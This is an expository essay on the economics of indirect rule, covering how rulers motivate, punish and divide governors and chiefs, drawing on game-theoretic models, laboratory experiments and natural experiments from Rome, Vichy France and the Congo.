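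Interventions also become rarer as both sides value the future more, until they almost disappear. But if everyone expects a ruler to fall next year, an agent has little to fear from a punishment the ruler may not be around to finish, and little to gain from the good relations that are supposed to follow it.

Padró i Miquel and Yared also consider a ruler who can pay the agent. A run of quiet periods can then lead to an arrangement in which the ruler pays for good results and never intervenes, while a run of unrest can lead to the cycle of interventions, with no pay. Two equally hard-working agents could end up under different arrangements because one was unlucky early on. The ruler needs to use force only because there is a limit to what the agent can pay in fines. Without that limit he would always prefer a fine, which hurts the agent and enriches the ruler.

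The ruler might also replace the agent. When replacement is easy, the ruler relies entirely on the threat of dismissal, and above a certain level of difficulty he relies entirely on intervention. This fits Machiavelli's two kingdoms fairly well. The sultan could rely on dismissal, while the king of France would have had to punish a baron and then leave him in place.

The Roman frontier on the Rhine is one of three historical cases that Padró i Miquel and Yared compare with the model. In AD 9 Arminius, a noble of the Cherusci tribe whom Rome had made a citizen, led a rising that destroyed three legions. Rome answered with a brutal campaign from AD 14 to 16. The emperor Tiberius then called off the war, and Rome went back to holding the tribes responsible for raids from their land. Rome later made a nephew of Arminius king of the Cherusci.

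This looks like the cycle in the model, though Padró i Miquel and Yared chose their cases to illustrate it. Their account of Chechnya fits the model less well. Russia invaded in 1999 and installed a new local ruler at the same time, whereas in the model a ruler either intervenes or replaces the agent. They attribute the difference to their assumption that all agents are identical. Moscow evidently thought some Chechen leaders would make better agents than others.

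### What a governor has to expect from his office

To stay loyal, a governor needs a post worth keeping as well as a fear of punishment. *Local agency costs of political centralization* (Myerson 2021) starts with an official who can steal the public funds in his charge and flee abroad. If he manages a budget of 100 a year, he will stay honest only if he expects his future rewards from the post to be worth at least 100. Economists call these rewards rents, meaning income beyond what he would need to take the job. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rent of 10 a year for as long as he serves honestly is just enough.

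The same reasoning applies to governors who could do worse things than steal, so a ruler has to promise more to an intermediary he entrusts with more. If a general could sell a fortress to the enemy for 1,000, the ruler has to offer him a career worth 1,000 to keep him loyal.

A ruler can try to recover these rents by selling the office. A candidate with enough money should be willing to pay up to 100 for a post with rents worth 100. But then the ruler has a reason to dismiss the new governor, however well he performs, and sell the post again. A governor who expects this will steal the budget at once, because he will lose the post anyway.

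A promise of future reward is therefore worth little if the ruler can break it freely. This is the central problem in Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008). A leader needs supporters but is tempted to deny what he owes them after they have helped him, so a leader whom no third party can judge can recruit only limited support. Myerson concludes that a leader does better to organise his supporters into a court that could bring him down. Myerson (2021) explains how such a court would protect governors. Senior courtiers, who already carry reports about officials to the ruler, can check whether a dismissed governor did what the ruler accuses him of. They have good reason to care, because a ruler who cheats one supporter may cheat them next.

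Machiavelli thought the sultan's freedom to recall his administrators strengthened his kingdom. On Myerson's argument it could also be a weakness, because an administrator whom the sultan can dismiss on a whim has less reason to refuse bribes or avoid stealing. To keep his governors loyal, the ruler has to take the risk of creating a group at the centre that can remove him, even though dominance was supposed to mean that no such coalition existed.

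A court may also not be enough to protect promised rewards. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers and limits the dictator's discretion over power and resources. By that standard, a council of courtiers with titles but no troops, ministries or money would not protect anyone's reward.

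### Officials who serve the ruler and fail the residents

A governor who never betrays the ruler may still govern badly, and Myerson's 2021 paper is mainly about why the ruler might not mind. He imagines a remote town where each resident can start a small business. A business's chance of success depends on public services, such as courts and roads, which one official manages. The official can spend the budget on these services or divert it, and nobody can directly see which he does.

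Together, the residents can estimate what the official spent from the share of their businesses that succeeded, because each of them knows whether his own did. In a town of 10,000 people, chance would typically move that share by less than half a percentage point. Myerson shows that if the residents can vote to dismiss the official when fewer businesses succeed than good services should produce, there is an equilibrium in which he spends at least the efficient amount and everyone is willing to invest.

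When only the ruler can dismiss the official, Myerson assumes that the ruler can learn from informants, accurately and free of charge, how many businesses succeeded. But the ruler has no reason to act on this information if the official gives him money instead. With a budget of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, there are equilibria in which the official spends nothing on the town, gives the ruler any amount up to 90, keeps the rest and never loses his post. The residents don't start any businesses because they know that these would fail.

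The residents' only leverage over the ruler is that he loses tax revenue if they don't start businesses. Fear of losing that revenue can lead him to insist on some public services. But Myerson proves that in every such equilibrium, spending on these services is below the efficient level, some residents stay out of taxable business, and those who invest gain little or nothing. Myerson opens with a 1983 complaint from Botswana, where the researcher Louise Fortmann told the Ministry of Local Government that an officer could harm his career by failing to meet a minister's plane but not by ignoring a village.

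Local elections don't guarantee good services. If residents distrust an official, they may vote him out even after a good year, and an official who expects this has no reason to spend anything on them. Myerson also leaves out services that affect other towns, such as a main road, which a central government might provide better.

In this model the town is badly run even though the ruler knows almost everything, whereas moral hazard usually suggests that a ruler suffers from knowing too little. Better monitoring, whether by informants or by AI, would therefore not help the residents, and it would not necessarily loosen the ruler's hold either. He has a loyal official who provides him with a steady income, though the town he rules is poorer.

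### Loyal or competent

A ruler filling a post may find that the ablest candidate is also the most dangerous, partly because a competent subordinate is better at judging when betrayal would succeed. Economists who study dictatorships describe this as a trade-off between loyalty and competence.

Suppose the ruler is weak in one year out of five. A rebel gains 10 if he revolts in a weak year, when the revolt succeeds, and loses 10 if he revolts in any other year, when it fails. A dull governor who can't recognise a weak year would lose 6 on average by revolting, so he stays loyal without any extra reward. An able governor waits for a weak year and then revolts, unless the ruler makes his post worth at least 10 to him.

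Dull governors have other disadvantages. In the earlier example, effort reduced the chance of unrest from 50 to 20 percent. If a less capable governor can only reduce it to 30 percent, the ruler has less evidence of whether the governor worked, and the threatened loss has to rise from 3.7 to 5.6. If the ruler punishes all unrest, he will punish an honest but dull governor three periods in ten. The ruler will also know less about his country, because his reports will come from people he chose for their poor judgement.

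Which type a ruler should prefer depends mainly on how vulnerable he is. A ruler who is often weak has the most to fear from able governors, although he may also need them most. Dominance should make the choice easier while it lasts, because an able governor can see that he has no good moment to revolt.

### Taking over and looking away

In Padró i Miquel and Yared's main model, the ruler has soldiers but few ways to reward the agent. In *Governing Local Bureaucracy in a Centralized State* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the ruler has another tool, which is to stop supervising a local official and let him steal.

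The ruler in the model can delegate to an official with supervision, delegate without supervision, or take over local affairs himself. Supervision lets him see results and prevents theft, but he never sees how hard the official works. If he takes over, he loses the official's local knowledge.

| What happens | What the ruler gets | What the official gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised delegation, official works | value of expertise + value of effort | value of the post − cost of effort |
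| Supervised delegation, official slacks | value of expertise | value of the post |
| Takeover | nothing | nothing |
| Unsupervised delegation | value of expertise − theft | value of the post + theft |

The ruler does best when he delegates to a hard-working official and supervises him. But if he supervises in every period whatever the results, the official has no reason to work. The ruler therefore has to threaten to take over after bad results, or promise to stop supervising after good ones. While it lasts, either course leaves him worse off than supervising an official who does nothing, so he will follow through only if he expects the official to start working again afterwards.

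In the equilibrium that is best for the ruler, the official usually starts by working hard under supervision. Each good result brings him closer to a reward and each bad one closer to punishment. The ruler delays both for as long as he can, but eventually he has to deliver one of them, and the relationship then settles into one of three patterns. The ruler may keep supervising but periodically take over and then delegate again. He may never take over but alternate between supervising and not supervising. Or he may supervise forever while the official slacks.

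How much the official's effort matters to the ruler determines which of these patterns are possible:

- If effort matters a great deal, an official with a poor early record ends up with periodic takeovers, and one with a good record ends up with periodic freedom to steal.
- If effort matters somewhat less, the ruler may look away for a time, but the relationship always ends in periodic takeovers.
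- If effort matters only moderately, the ruler no longer tolerates theft. A poor record leads to periodic takeovers and a good record leads to permanent slacking.
- If effort matters little, the official ends up slacking permanently, though the ruler may take over for a time first.

Liu and colleagues call this a trilemma, in which the ruler can't have local expertise, hard work and honesty all at once in the long run. They also find that ignoring theft is easier to sustain when there is more to steal. The ruler loses more in the periods when he ignores it, but the prospect of stealing more makes the official work harder the rest of the time. This outweighs the loss when effort matters enough.

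The English East India Company is one example. In the early seventeenth century it banned its captains from trading on their own account and confiscated the goods and ships of those it caught. From the 1660s it allowed much of this trade, partly as payment for good service, and its captains explored new ports. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, the Company could collect land taxes in Bengal and needed the captains' initiative less. It began to restrict private trade again, and its trading network in Asia shrank.

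The Company's history supports the idea that a ruler may tolerate private profit as a reward for effort. It is weaker evidence for a cycle. The Company relaxed its rules for about a century and then tightened them when its main source of money changed, but the ruler in the model alternates even when nothing outside the relationship has changed.

Liu and colleagues' account of China has a similar difficulty. They argue that before 2012 Beijing motivated local officials with both temporary takeovers and tolerated perks, and that after it cracked down on the perks, many officials slacked. In the model, any one official ends up with either takeovers or tolerated theft. The whole country could show both if some localities had poor early records and others good ones, but Liu and colleagues describe national policy and don't sort localities this way.

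A good record can bring a lasting reward in Liu and colleagues' model but not in Padró i Miquel and Yared's main model, where any relief is temporary and interventions always return. The difference comes largely from the tools available to the ruler, since Padró i Miquel and Yared also find a lasting peaceful arrangement once they let the ruler pay. Liu and colleagues liken their lasting rewards to a 2015 model by Myerson, in which the ruler postpones an official's rents until late in his career. Myerson interpreted these postponed rents as the rise of an aristocracy. If he is right, the sultan's servants may turn into something like barons because the sultan is keeping his promises to them.

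### One ruler and one governor

Most of these results describe a ruler who deals with one intermediary under conditions that don't change. Padró i Miquel and Yared point out that such models can't explain why indirect rule begins or ends. The models also assume that an intermediary's effort affects unrest only in the same period, although a governor who spends ten years building a good police force will leave his successor a quieter province. They further assume that both sides know each other's costs, but a new conqueror usually doesn't know how hard a governor finds it to keep order, and may use the first few disturbances to find out.

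The ruler in these models also never loses power. He can always take over a province and run it with his own staff, badly but well enough to make the threat of doing so credible. This may not be true of a victor who has an army but no clerks. A medieval German emperor, with his few dozen officials, could hardly have threatened to run a duchy himself.

The most important omission is joint action by the agents. Padró i Miquel and Yared observe that Rome mostly used its legions as a threat, so that one legion could keep several client rulers in order. This works only if the legion rarely has to be in two places at once. Suppose a ruler has ten governors and one army, and each province has unrest in 20 percent of periods, independently of the others. Two or more provinces will have unrest in the same period about 62 percent of the time, even if every governor is working hard and none are colluding.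 The ruler can cope with that by forgiving most incidents, as in the example. Forgiveness does not help if the governors agree to stop working at the same time, because each of them knows that the army can go to only one province.

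## When local authorities resist together

A ruler who can defeat any one local authority may still lose to a coalition of them. Suppose he has an army of 100,000 and governs through fifty local authorities with 5,000 armed men each. He outnumbers each of them twenty to one, but any twenty-one together would outnumber him, so he is dominant only while no coalition that large has formed.

Joint disobedience can also shrink a ruler's army without a battle. If one province in fifty stops sending taxes, the ruler loses about 2 percent of his revenue and can send troops to collect it. If forty stop, he loses 80 percent and soon can't pay the troops he would need to send.

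The first authority to resist faces the ruler's whole army alone, so even an authority that hates the ruler will obey if it expects the others to obey.

### One ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ. The model works equally well for local authorities. The numbers below come from a version that Cason and Mui (2012) used for laboratory experiments in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2014.

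The ruler can leave groups A and B alone, take from one and give the other a share, or take from both. A and B then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1 whether or not it succeeds, and it succeeds only if both groups resist. Each cell lists the payoffs for the ruler, A and B, in that order.

| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
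|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from A, share with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler robs a group, it loses 6 but he gains only 3, because the other half is wasted. When he robs A alone, he gives B 1 of his 3.

Robbing both groups is risky for the ruler because they may resist together. Each group then gets 7 if both resist, 2 if it submits and 1 if it resists alone, so it should resist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will.

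Robbing A alone is much safer. B, the only group that could help A, gets 9 by staying out, but would get 7 by joining a successful resistance or 8 by resisting alone. B therefore stays out whatever A does. A can foresee this and submits, since resisting alone would reduce its payoff from 2 to 1. The three parties' total payoff falls from 22 to 19.

Madison hoped that the neighbours would help, which fits the case where a ruler takes from both groups. If the ruler takes only from group A, Machiavelli's doubt that they would help fits instead.

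Resistance is more likely when the same parties meet repeatedly. In Weingast's solution, as Cason and Mui describe it, each group resists any abuse of either group as long as the other has always done the same. If one of them ever stays out, the ruler robs both from then on and nobody resists. When the ruler robs A, B gets 9 today and 2 in every later round if it stays out, or 7 today and 8 in every later round if it resists. Resisting gives B 2 less today but 6 more in each later round, so B does better by resisting if it values the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. Even a fairly impatient and entirely selfish B would therefore defend A, and a ruler who expects this would leave both alone.

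The theory shows that two groups can restrain a ruler but doesn't predict that they will, because the repeated game has other equilibria. In one, the ruler robs A in every round and neither group ever resists. If A and B both expect this outcome, neither can gain by resisting alone.

### Why clear limits help

In the game, B can see at once that the ruler has robbed A. A real governor who sees a decree has to decide whether it is an abuse or an ordinary tax, and then guess whether other governors agree.

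Suppose that resistance works only if all eight authorities join, and the payoffs are the same as when the ruler robs both groups. If each has a 70 percent chance of regarding a vague decree as grounds for resistance, an authority that sees it that way has only an 8 percent chance that the other seven all agree. It needs at least a one-in-six chance, so it submits. If a written rule makes the breach obvious and raises each authority's chance of seeing grounds for resistance to 95 percent, the other seven will all agree 70 percent of the time, and resisting is clearly worth the risk. The rule helps even without police to enforce it, because each authority now knows when the others are likely to act.

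Weingast calls limits of this kind self-enforcing, meaning that the ruler respects them out of self-interest. Magna Carta, an attempt at such a limit, barred King John from raising certain taxes without the common counsel of the kingdom and allowed a committee of twenty-five barons to seize his castles and lands if he broke its terms. John had the Pope annul it within three months, and a civil war followed. The limit was clear enough for many barons to act on, but it didn't deter the king.

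A ruler who wants to prevent joint resistance will do better with vague powers and separate bargains than with a uniform rule, because a governor who has a private deal with the ruler can't easily tell whether the treatment a neighbour complains of threatens him too.

### Bribes that nobody has to pay

In Weingast's game, B receives a share of what the ruler takes from A. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) instead describes a ruler who exploits every group without having to pay any of them for support.

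Their model has a ruler and two groups of producers, who must cooperate to depose him. If one group proposes deposing him, the ruler imposes a punitive tax on it and gives the proceeds to the other group. Each group can foresee this, so neither makes the proposal.

An example with invented numbers shows what the ruler needs for this to work. Each of two groups produces 10 a year, of which the ruler takes 6. If both agree to remove him, each will keep its whole 10. When one group proposes removal, the ruler can confiscate its 10 and offer that to the other group, along with a year free of tax. The second group would get 20 this year and 4 a year afterwards if it refused to join the challenge, or 10 every year if it joined. By joining, it gives up 10 this year and gains 6 a year from next year. If it values each year at 0.9 of the one before, those gains are worth 54 now, so it joins and the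 ruler falls.

Now suppose that foreign donors give the ruler 50 a year, which will stop if he loses power. He can add this to his offer, so the second group would give up 60 now by joining a challenge, for later gains still worth only 54. It would therefore refuse, and the first group stays silent because proposing a challenge would ruin it. Since no one proposes a challenge, the ruler never has to make the offer and spends all 50 on himself.

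A short-sighted group is cheaper to buy off. If the second group valued each year half as much as the one before, the later gains would be worth 6, and the ruler could outbid them without foreign aid. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this kind of rule is more likely where aid or natural resources give the ruler money to buy off opponents, where the groups are short-sighted, where productivity is low, and where the groups are more unequal, because productive groups are harder to buy off. Their example is Mobutu, who governed Congo for more than three decades.

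An observer would therefore learn little from seeing who receives money from the ruler. A province with no favoured group and no revolts might be content, or its people might be keeping quiet because they know what would happen to the first to complain. Cesare Borgia's pensions alerted the Orsini because he actually paid them out, but a bribe that the ruler only threatens to pay gives no such warning.

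For the threat to be credible, the second group must believe that the ruler will pay once the danger has passed, which is the commitment problem again. Having the cash at hand helps, and so does a record of paying. The number of authorities the ruler must win over also matters. One rebel's confiscated property is a large bribe for one neighbour, but divided among thirty it may not be enough to sway any of them. But if a revolt needs twenty-one members and has exactly twenty-one, the ruler has to bribe only one.

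### Fifty authorities and a bad year

Governors who never speak to each other can still revolt at the same time, either by chance or because something has affected them all. The example below uses invented numbers to compare these two cases.

Suppose a ruler has fifty local authorities, each with a 1 percent chance of revolting in any year. He can put down up to four revolts in a year but loses control if there are five or more. If the revolts are independent of one another, five or more will occur in the same year about once in 7,000 years, which is too rare for any dynasty to need to worry about.

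The example can also include a shock, such as a lost war, a failed harvest or the ruler's death, that strikes on average once every twenty years. In a year with a shock, each authority's chance of revolting rises to 20 percent, so the ruler can expect about ten revolts, with a 98 percent chance of at least five. The risk of losing control is now nearly 5 percent a year, and almost all of it comes from the years with a shock.

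The shock also makes revolts more common, raising each authority's average chance from 1 percent to just under 2 percent a year. This explains only a small part of the change, and the rest comes from revolts happening in the same years. If revolts were still independent at the higher average chance, the ruler would lose control about once in 350 years.

The number of authorities matters much less when the same shock affects them all. In the table below, the ruler can still handle only four revolts a year.

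| Number of authorities | Loses control, independent revolts | Loses control, with the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | once in about 220,000 years | once in about 35 years |
| 50 | once in about 7,000 years | once in about 20 years |
| 100 | once in about 290 years | once in about 19 years |

In this example, the ruler's risk depends more on whether provinces tend to revolt together than on how many there are. Merging his fifty provinces into twenty-five would make him far safer if they revolted independently, but with the shared shock it reduces his yearly risk only from about 5 percent to about 3 percent.

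The conclusion depends on the invented figures, and a shock that raised each chance to only 3 percent would do much less damage. But the example may also understate the danger to the ruler. It assumes that he can still put down four revolts in a year when he has just lost a war, and that the authorities don't watch one another. In practice, news that three provinces have risen and the army is busy would encourage a fourth to revolt.

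A ruler can't prevent bad harvests, but he can avoid creating other shocks. If he imposes a new tax on all fifty provinces on the same day, every governor has the same grievance at once. Introducing it in two provinces a year would bring in money more slowly, but he would have only a couple of angry governors to deal with at a time. A society whose local authorities differ in religion, trade and climate may also be easier to hold than a more uniform one, because their bad years are less likely to coincide.

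### Students in the ruler's place

Cason and Mui ran Weingast's game with students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. Each group of three had one leader and two responders. The instructions didn't mention rulers or resistance. The leader, called "Person 1", chose one of four "earnings squares", and then each responder chose X or Y. A session lasted about fifty rounds, and everybody learned all the choices and payoffs after each round.

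Their first study, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007), mixed the groups in every round so that players could not build relationships. Leaders left both responders alone in only 7 percent of rounds when the responders could not communicate. When the responders could message each other about whether they meant to resist, this rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they sent the messages before or after the leader chose. The messages were not binding, and a selfish responder who was receiving a share would have ignored them.

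The later study added 378 students and let groups stay together, some for all fifty rounds and some for eight. For others, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each round and disbanded the group if it came up eight. In half the versions, the responders could send each other a private message, X or Y, after seeing the leader's choice. The table gives averages for the rounds after the first twenty. "Abuse" is the share of rounds in which the leader took from somebody, and "joint resistance" is the share of divide-and-rule attempts that both responders resisted.

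| How long groups stayed together | Abuse, no messages | Abuse, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die showed eight | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Messages reduced abuse in every version, though the statistical evidence was weak for the eight-round groups. Repeated play without messages helped less than Weingast's solution might suggest. It clearly reduced abuse only in the fifty-round groups, where leaders still robbed somebody in two rounds out of three.

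Leaders also learned to divide the responders by robbing one at a time. Many tried robbing both in the first ten rounds, but the responders jointly defeated 69 percent of those attempts. After those rounds, about 95 percent of all abuse targeted a single responder. The payoffs explain the change. A leader who robs both gains 6 if he succeeds and loses 6 if he fails, so in a single round he comes out ahead on average only if joint resistance is less likely than not. A leader who robs one gains 2 or loses 6, so he comes out ahead on average if the chance of joint resistance is below one in four. The table shows a rate of joint resistance above one in four in only one of the eight conditions.

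These rates probably understate the resistance that leaders had reason to expect. A leader who meets determined responders stops robbing them, and his group drops out of the count. As Cason and Mui point out, the attempts that remain in later rounds are mostly against responders who have given up.

### The responder with something to lose

B is the person who decides whether divide-and-rule works, and the experiments show this in two ways.

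Joint resistance followed between 48 and 70 percent of the time when both responders signalled that they intended to resist, but less than 4 percent of the time when only the victim did. The other responder learned nothing new from a victim's complaint, since anyone would complain at losing 6. A promise from the other responder was informative because some students were willing to lose money to stop the leader and some were not, and without messages nobody could tell which sort that responder was.

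Leaders also tended to punish a B who resisted. In the eight-round groups where abuse persisted, there were nine cases in which only B resisted in the first round, and in eight of them the leader made B the next victim. When both responders resisted, the leader made B the next victim in ten of thirteen cases. Repetition thus lets A and B build trust, but it also lets the ruler punish whoever resists, much as he punishes a single agent for unrest.

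Cason and Mui tested this explanation by shuffling the responders' labels every round, so that the leader could not tell which of them had resisted before. Without messages, B's rate of resistance rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent and joint resistance from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. Hiding who had resisted helped resistance at least as much as letting the responders talk did.

A ruler therefore benefits from knowing who is organising against him. In the 2007 experiment, Cason and Mui also let leaders read the messages in one version. Responders wrote different things in that version, and leaders used the messages to choose their victims. This is one reason cheap AI surveillance of organisers would matter. The later paper cites a Chinese rule that microblog users must register under their real names. It also suggests that even a choir or a football club could worry such a ruler, because people who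 meet regularly learn which of their neighbours would stand by them.

Two experiments from 2015 make the game a little more like politics. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui let responders write freely instead of sending a bare signal, and the rate of successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent. This effect is larger than any in the table above, and real governors can also write to each other. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, they replaced each person with a group that had to reach a joint decision. Rates of resistance and abuse were the same as for individuals. This matters because many local authorities are councils or boards.

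### Students, governors and generals

The students at Purdue typically earned between 25 and 40 US dollars for a session. Failed resistance cost them one unit of play money, while a governor who fails may lose his life and his family's land. In the game, when the leader robs both responders, each should resist if there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other will too. If failure left a responder with −20 instead of 1, that chance would have to be about 81 percent. For this reason alone, one would expect governors to resist less than students.

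Other differences could make it easier for governors to resist together. They may have known one another for decades and married into one another's families. They may also have followers who will desert them if they submit. But the ruler will have chosen some of them for their loyalty, and unlike the students, the governors will not know exactly how many must join for a revolt to succeed.

The percentages therefore can't be carried over to a real society. Even in the laboratory, the rate of joint resistance ranged from zero to 89 percent across the six sessions in which groups stayed together for fifty rounds and could send messages, although the rules and payoffs were identical.

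The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. Private communication and anonymity helped responders who had little at stake and no training in conspiracy, and there is no obvious reason they would help people with more to fear any less. The students in the leader's role learned on their own, within about ten rounds, to rob one person at a time and turn on anyone who helped the victim, and a real ruler has more time to learn this and more to gain from it.

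## Field and natural experiments on delegated rule

Studies of real governors and chiefs avoid the small stakes of laboratory experiments, but they must account for how rulers choose where to delegate. If an occupier puts his own officers in charge of rebellious districts and leaves quiet ones to local leaders, delegation will appear to reduce unrest even if it has no effect.

Researchers have two ways around this problem. In a field experiment, they randomly assign treatments to real places. In a natural experiment, they look for an accident that assigned treatments in much the same way, such as a border drawn without regard to the villages on either side. Field experiments give firmer answers, but no government will choose at random who rules its provinces, so researchers rely on natural experiments for the larger questions.

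### The line across France

After defeating France in June 1940, Germany occupied the north and west and left most of the south to a French government based at Vichy. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) used the line between the two zones as a natural experiment. They argued that the line was arbitrary at the local level, so communes (the smallest units of French local government) a few kilometres apart on either side of it should have differed only in who ruled them. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

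Ferwerda and Miller found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side and concluded that devolving authority reduces resistance to an occupier. They attributed this to co-optation. Groups with a share of power under Vichy were less likely to resist, while violent resistance was heavier in regions dominated by groups Vichy had excluded.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, objected that the line was not arbitrary with respect to double-track railways, which saboteurs attacked far more than anything else. The line ran close to these railways in places, and most of the communes with double track near it were on the German side, so the German zone would have had more sabotage whoever governed it.

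Kocher and Monteiro tested this in the four departments that Ferwerda and Miller had studied, using Ferwerda and Miller's sabotage counts and their own railway map. The table below is calculated from their results. The last column gives what the Vichy zone's average would have been if double track had run through the same share of communes there as in the German zone.

| Distance from the line | Acts of sabotage per commune, German zone | Acts of sabotage per commune, Vichy zone | Vichy zone, adjusted for railways |
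|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Within 10 km | 1.02 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Within 20 km | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

The railways account for the whole difference between the zones within 20 kilometres, but for only about half of it within 5 kilometres, where the natural experiment ought to work best. The other half is uncertain because only nine communes on the Vichy side of the 5-kilometre strip had double track. The true difference between railway communes in the two zones could be anything from about two fewer acts of sabotage on the German side to four or five more.

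The strip also has a gap in the middle, because Ferwerda and Miller left out every commune that the line crossed. The records don't show on which side of the line attacks in those communes took place. Kocher and Monteiro count 119 communes centred within 2.5 kilometres of the line, and this rule removes 106 of them.

Attacks on German personnel and their collaborators are a useful second test because they don't require a railway. Kocher and Monteiro compared attacks in the two zones separately for communes with and without double track. Only two of the eight comparisons showed more attacks in the German zone, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant.

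Ferwerda and Miller answered an early version of the criticism in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*. A comparison of nine communes with twenty-two can't rule out a real effect. But they originally claimed that the demarcation line had produced a fair comparison, and Kocher and Monteiro are right that it did not do so for railways. Devolution may have calmed resistance in France, but comparing the two sides of this line doesn't show that it did.

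The claim about co-optation is partly separate, because it concerns which groups resisted as well as which side of the line they lived on. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* describes a project that uses some of the same data. A preliminary finding is that both French resistance and German repression depended on how many political extremists of left and right a locality had. This fits the idea that local politics mattered, but the evidence is correlational because left-wing voters were not distributed among communes at random.

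The two zones also differed less than their names suggest. French prefects and police did much of the daily work of government in the German zone too, and German troops moved into the Vichy zone in November 1942, well before the resistance peaked. The comparison is therefore between more and less delegation, and it covers only part of a four-year war.

### Tax collectors in Kananga

A cleaner but narrower test of delegation comes from Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2018 the city used state agents to collect property tax in some neighbourhoods and city chiefs in others, with neighbourhoods assigned at random. Bergeron, Kabue Ngindu and Tourek describe city chiefs as informal leaders whom local notables select. The chiefs settle disputes, provide local public goods and help decide who benefits from development programmes. They are local authorities by the definition used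 here, though minor ones.

*Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2022) reports that the chiefs raised the share of owners who paid by 3.2 percentage points and revenue by 44 percent, compared with state agents. If the typical payment was about the same under both kinds of collector, only around 7 percent of owners paid when state agents collected, and about nine in ten still paid nothing when chiefs did. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since an earlier version of the paper gives the number of properties as 45,162.

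The chiefs also took more bribes, an agency cost that residents paid while the treasury gained. Balán and colleagues found no damage to people's trust in the government or their willingness to pay tax in principle.

A chief might collect more tax than a stranger for two reasons. He may be more persuasive, perhaps because a household will need him in its next quarrel with a neighbour, or he may know which households are likely to pay. Suppose 20 of the 100 households on a street would pay if visited, and the collector has time to visit 40. A stranger who picks households at random will find about 8 payers. A chief who knows who has just sold a goat or started a job might find 12, even if he is no more persuasive than the stranger.

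To separate these explanations, Balán and colleagues included neighbourhoods where state agents consulted the chief before collecting. These agents had the chief's information but not his authority. Balán and colleagues conclude that chiefs did better mainly by targeting households that were likely to pay. Chiefs don't seem to have been more persuasive than state agents with the households they visited.

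The explanation matters because a ruler can copy a chief's information more easily than his standing. If a chief is valuable for what he knows, the state can ask him, write down the answers and send its own agents next time. A chief who expects this may keep his best information to himself, but a single tax campaign is too short to show how often this happens, because chiefs need time to learn what the state does with their advice.

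Random assignment of the collectors makes this the strongest causal evidence in this section, but it concerns one of the least threatening demands a ruler can make of a local authority. The government had recently made a much more threatening demand around Kananga. It refused to recognise a hereditary chief, known by his title Kamuina Nsapu, and its forces killed him in August 2016. The rebellion that followed spread across the region and drove more than a million people from their homes.

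### When armed groups learn to do without chiefs

In the east of the same country, armed groups face a similar choice in every village they take. In *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, Soeren Henn and three colleagues reconstructed 249 spells of control by 41 groups in 106 villages of North Kivu since 1990. The average spell lasted about four years, and a group typically kept about ten armed men in a village. The groups clearly had enough force to kill any chief who refused them, but too few people to hear disputes, count households and collect taxes without help.

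Few written records survive from these years, so the researchers relied on residents' memories. In 2015 they spent a week in each village with five to ten residents who knew its history and interviewed six randomly chosen households in private. To date events, they asked whether each one happened before or after a local event that everyone remembered, such as a flood or the opening of a school.

At the start of a spell, chiefs organised collection of the head tax, a flat tax on households, in 68 percent of cases. They administered justice in 23 percent and ran campaigns to persuade villagers of the group's legitimacy in 25 percent. Groups with foreign backing or foreign members relied on chiefs most for tasks that outsiders find hard. Chiefs campaigned for these groups in 35 percent of cases and recruited fighters in 30 percent, compared with 10 percent and 3 percent for local militias.

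Henn and colleagues also scored each chief's power on measures ranging from whether he had been properly enthroned to whether villagers thought he could control the rain. Groups left more of the administration and the courts to powerful chiefs. The overall relationship was statistically weak when the researchers relied on villagers' opinions of a chief's power, but much stronger when they predicted his power from facts such as his family and his customary ownership of the land. A chief's power made no clear difference to who collected taxes.

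More surprisingly, the armed groups delegated less to chiefs of their own ethnic group and more to chiefs who shared the villagers' ethnicity. A ruler who worried mainly about loyalty would delegate more to chiefs of his own ethnic group. Henn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that groups use chiefs for the legitimacy they lack. A chief of the group's own ethnicity may be trustworthy, but he can't add much to the legitimacy it already has.

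As a group stayed longer in a village, it moved towards direct rule by taking over the courts and adding its own taxes on roads, mills and markets. The chief kept collecting the head tax. He campaigned for the group less often, and the group did not replace his campaigns with its own.

Henn and colleagues regard indirect rule as temporary, something a group abandons once it has enough legitimacy from the chief's campaigns and enough knowledge of the village to bypass him. The order of events supports this, and so does the Kananga finding that a chief's advantage is largely information. But nobody measured what the groups knew or how far villagers accepted them each year. Chiefs may also have stopped campaigning because a group that had held a village for five years no longer cared what the villagers thought.

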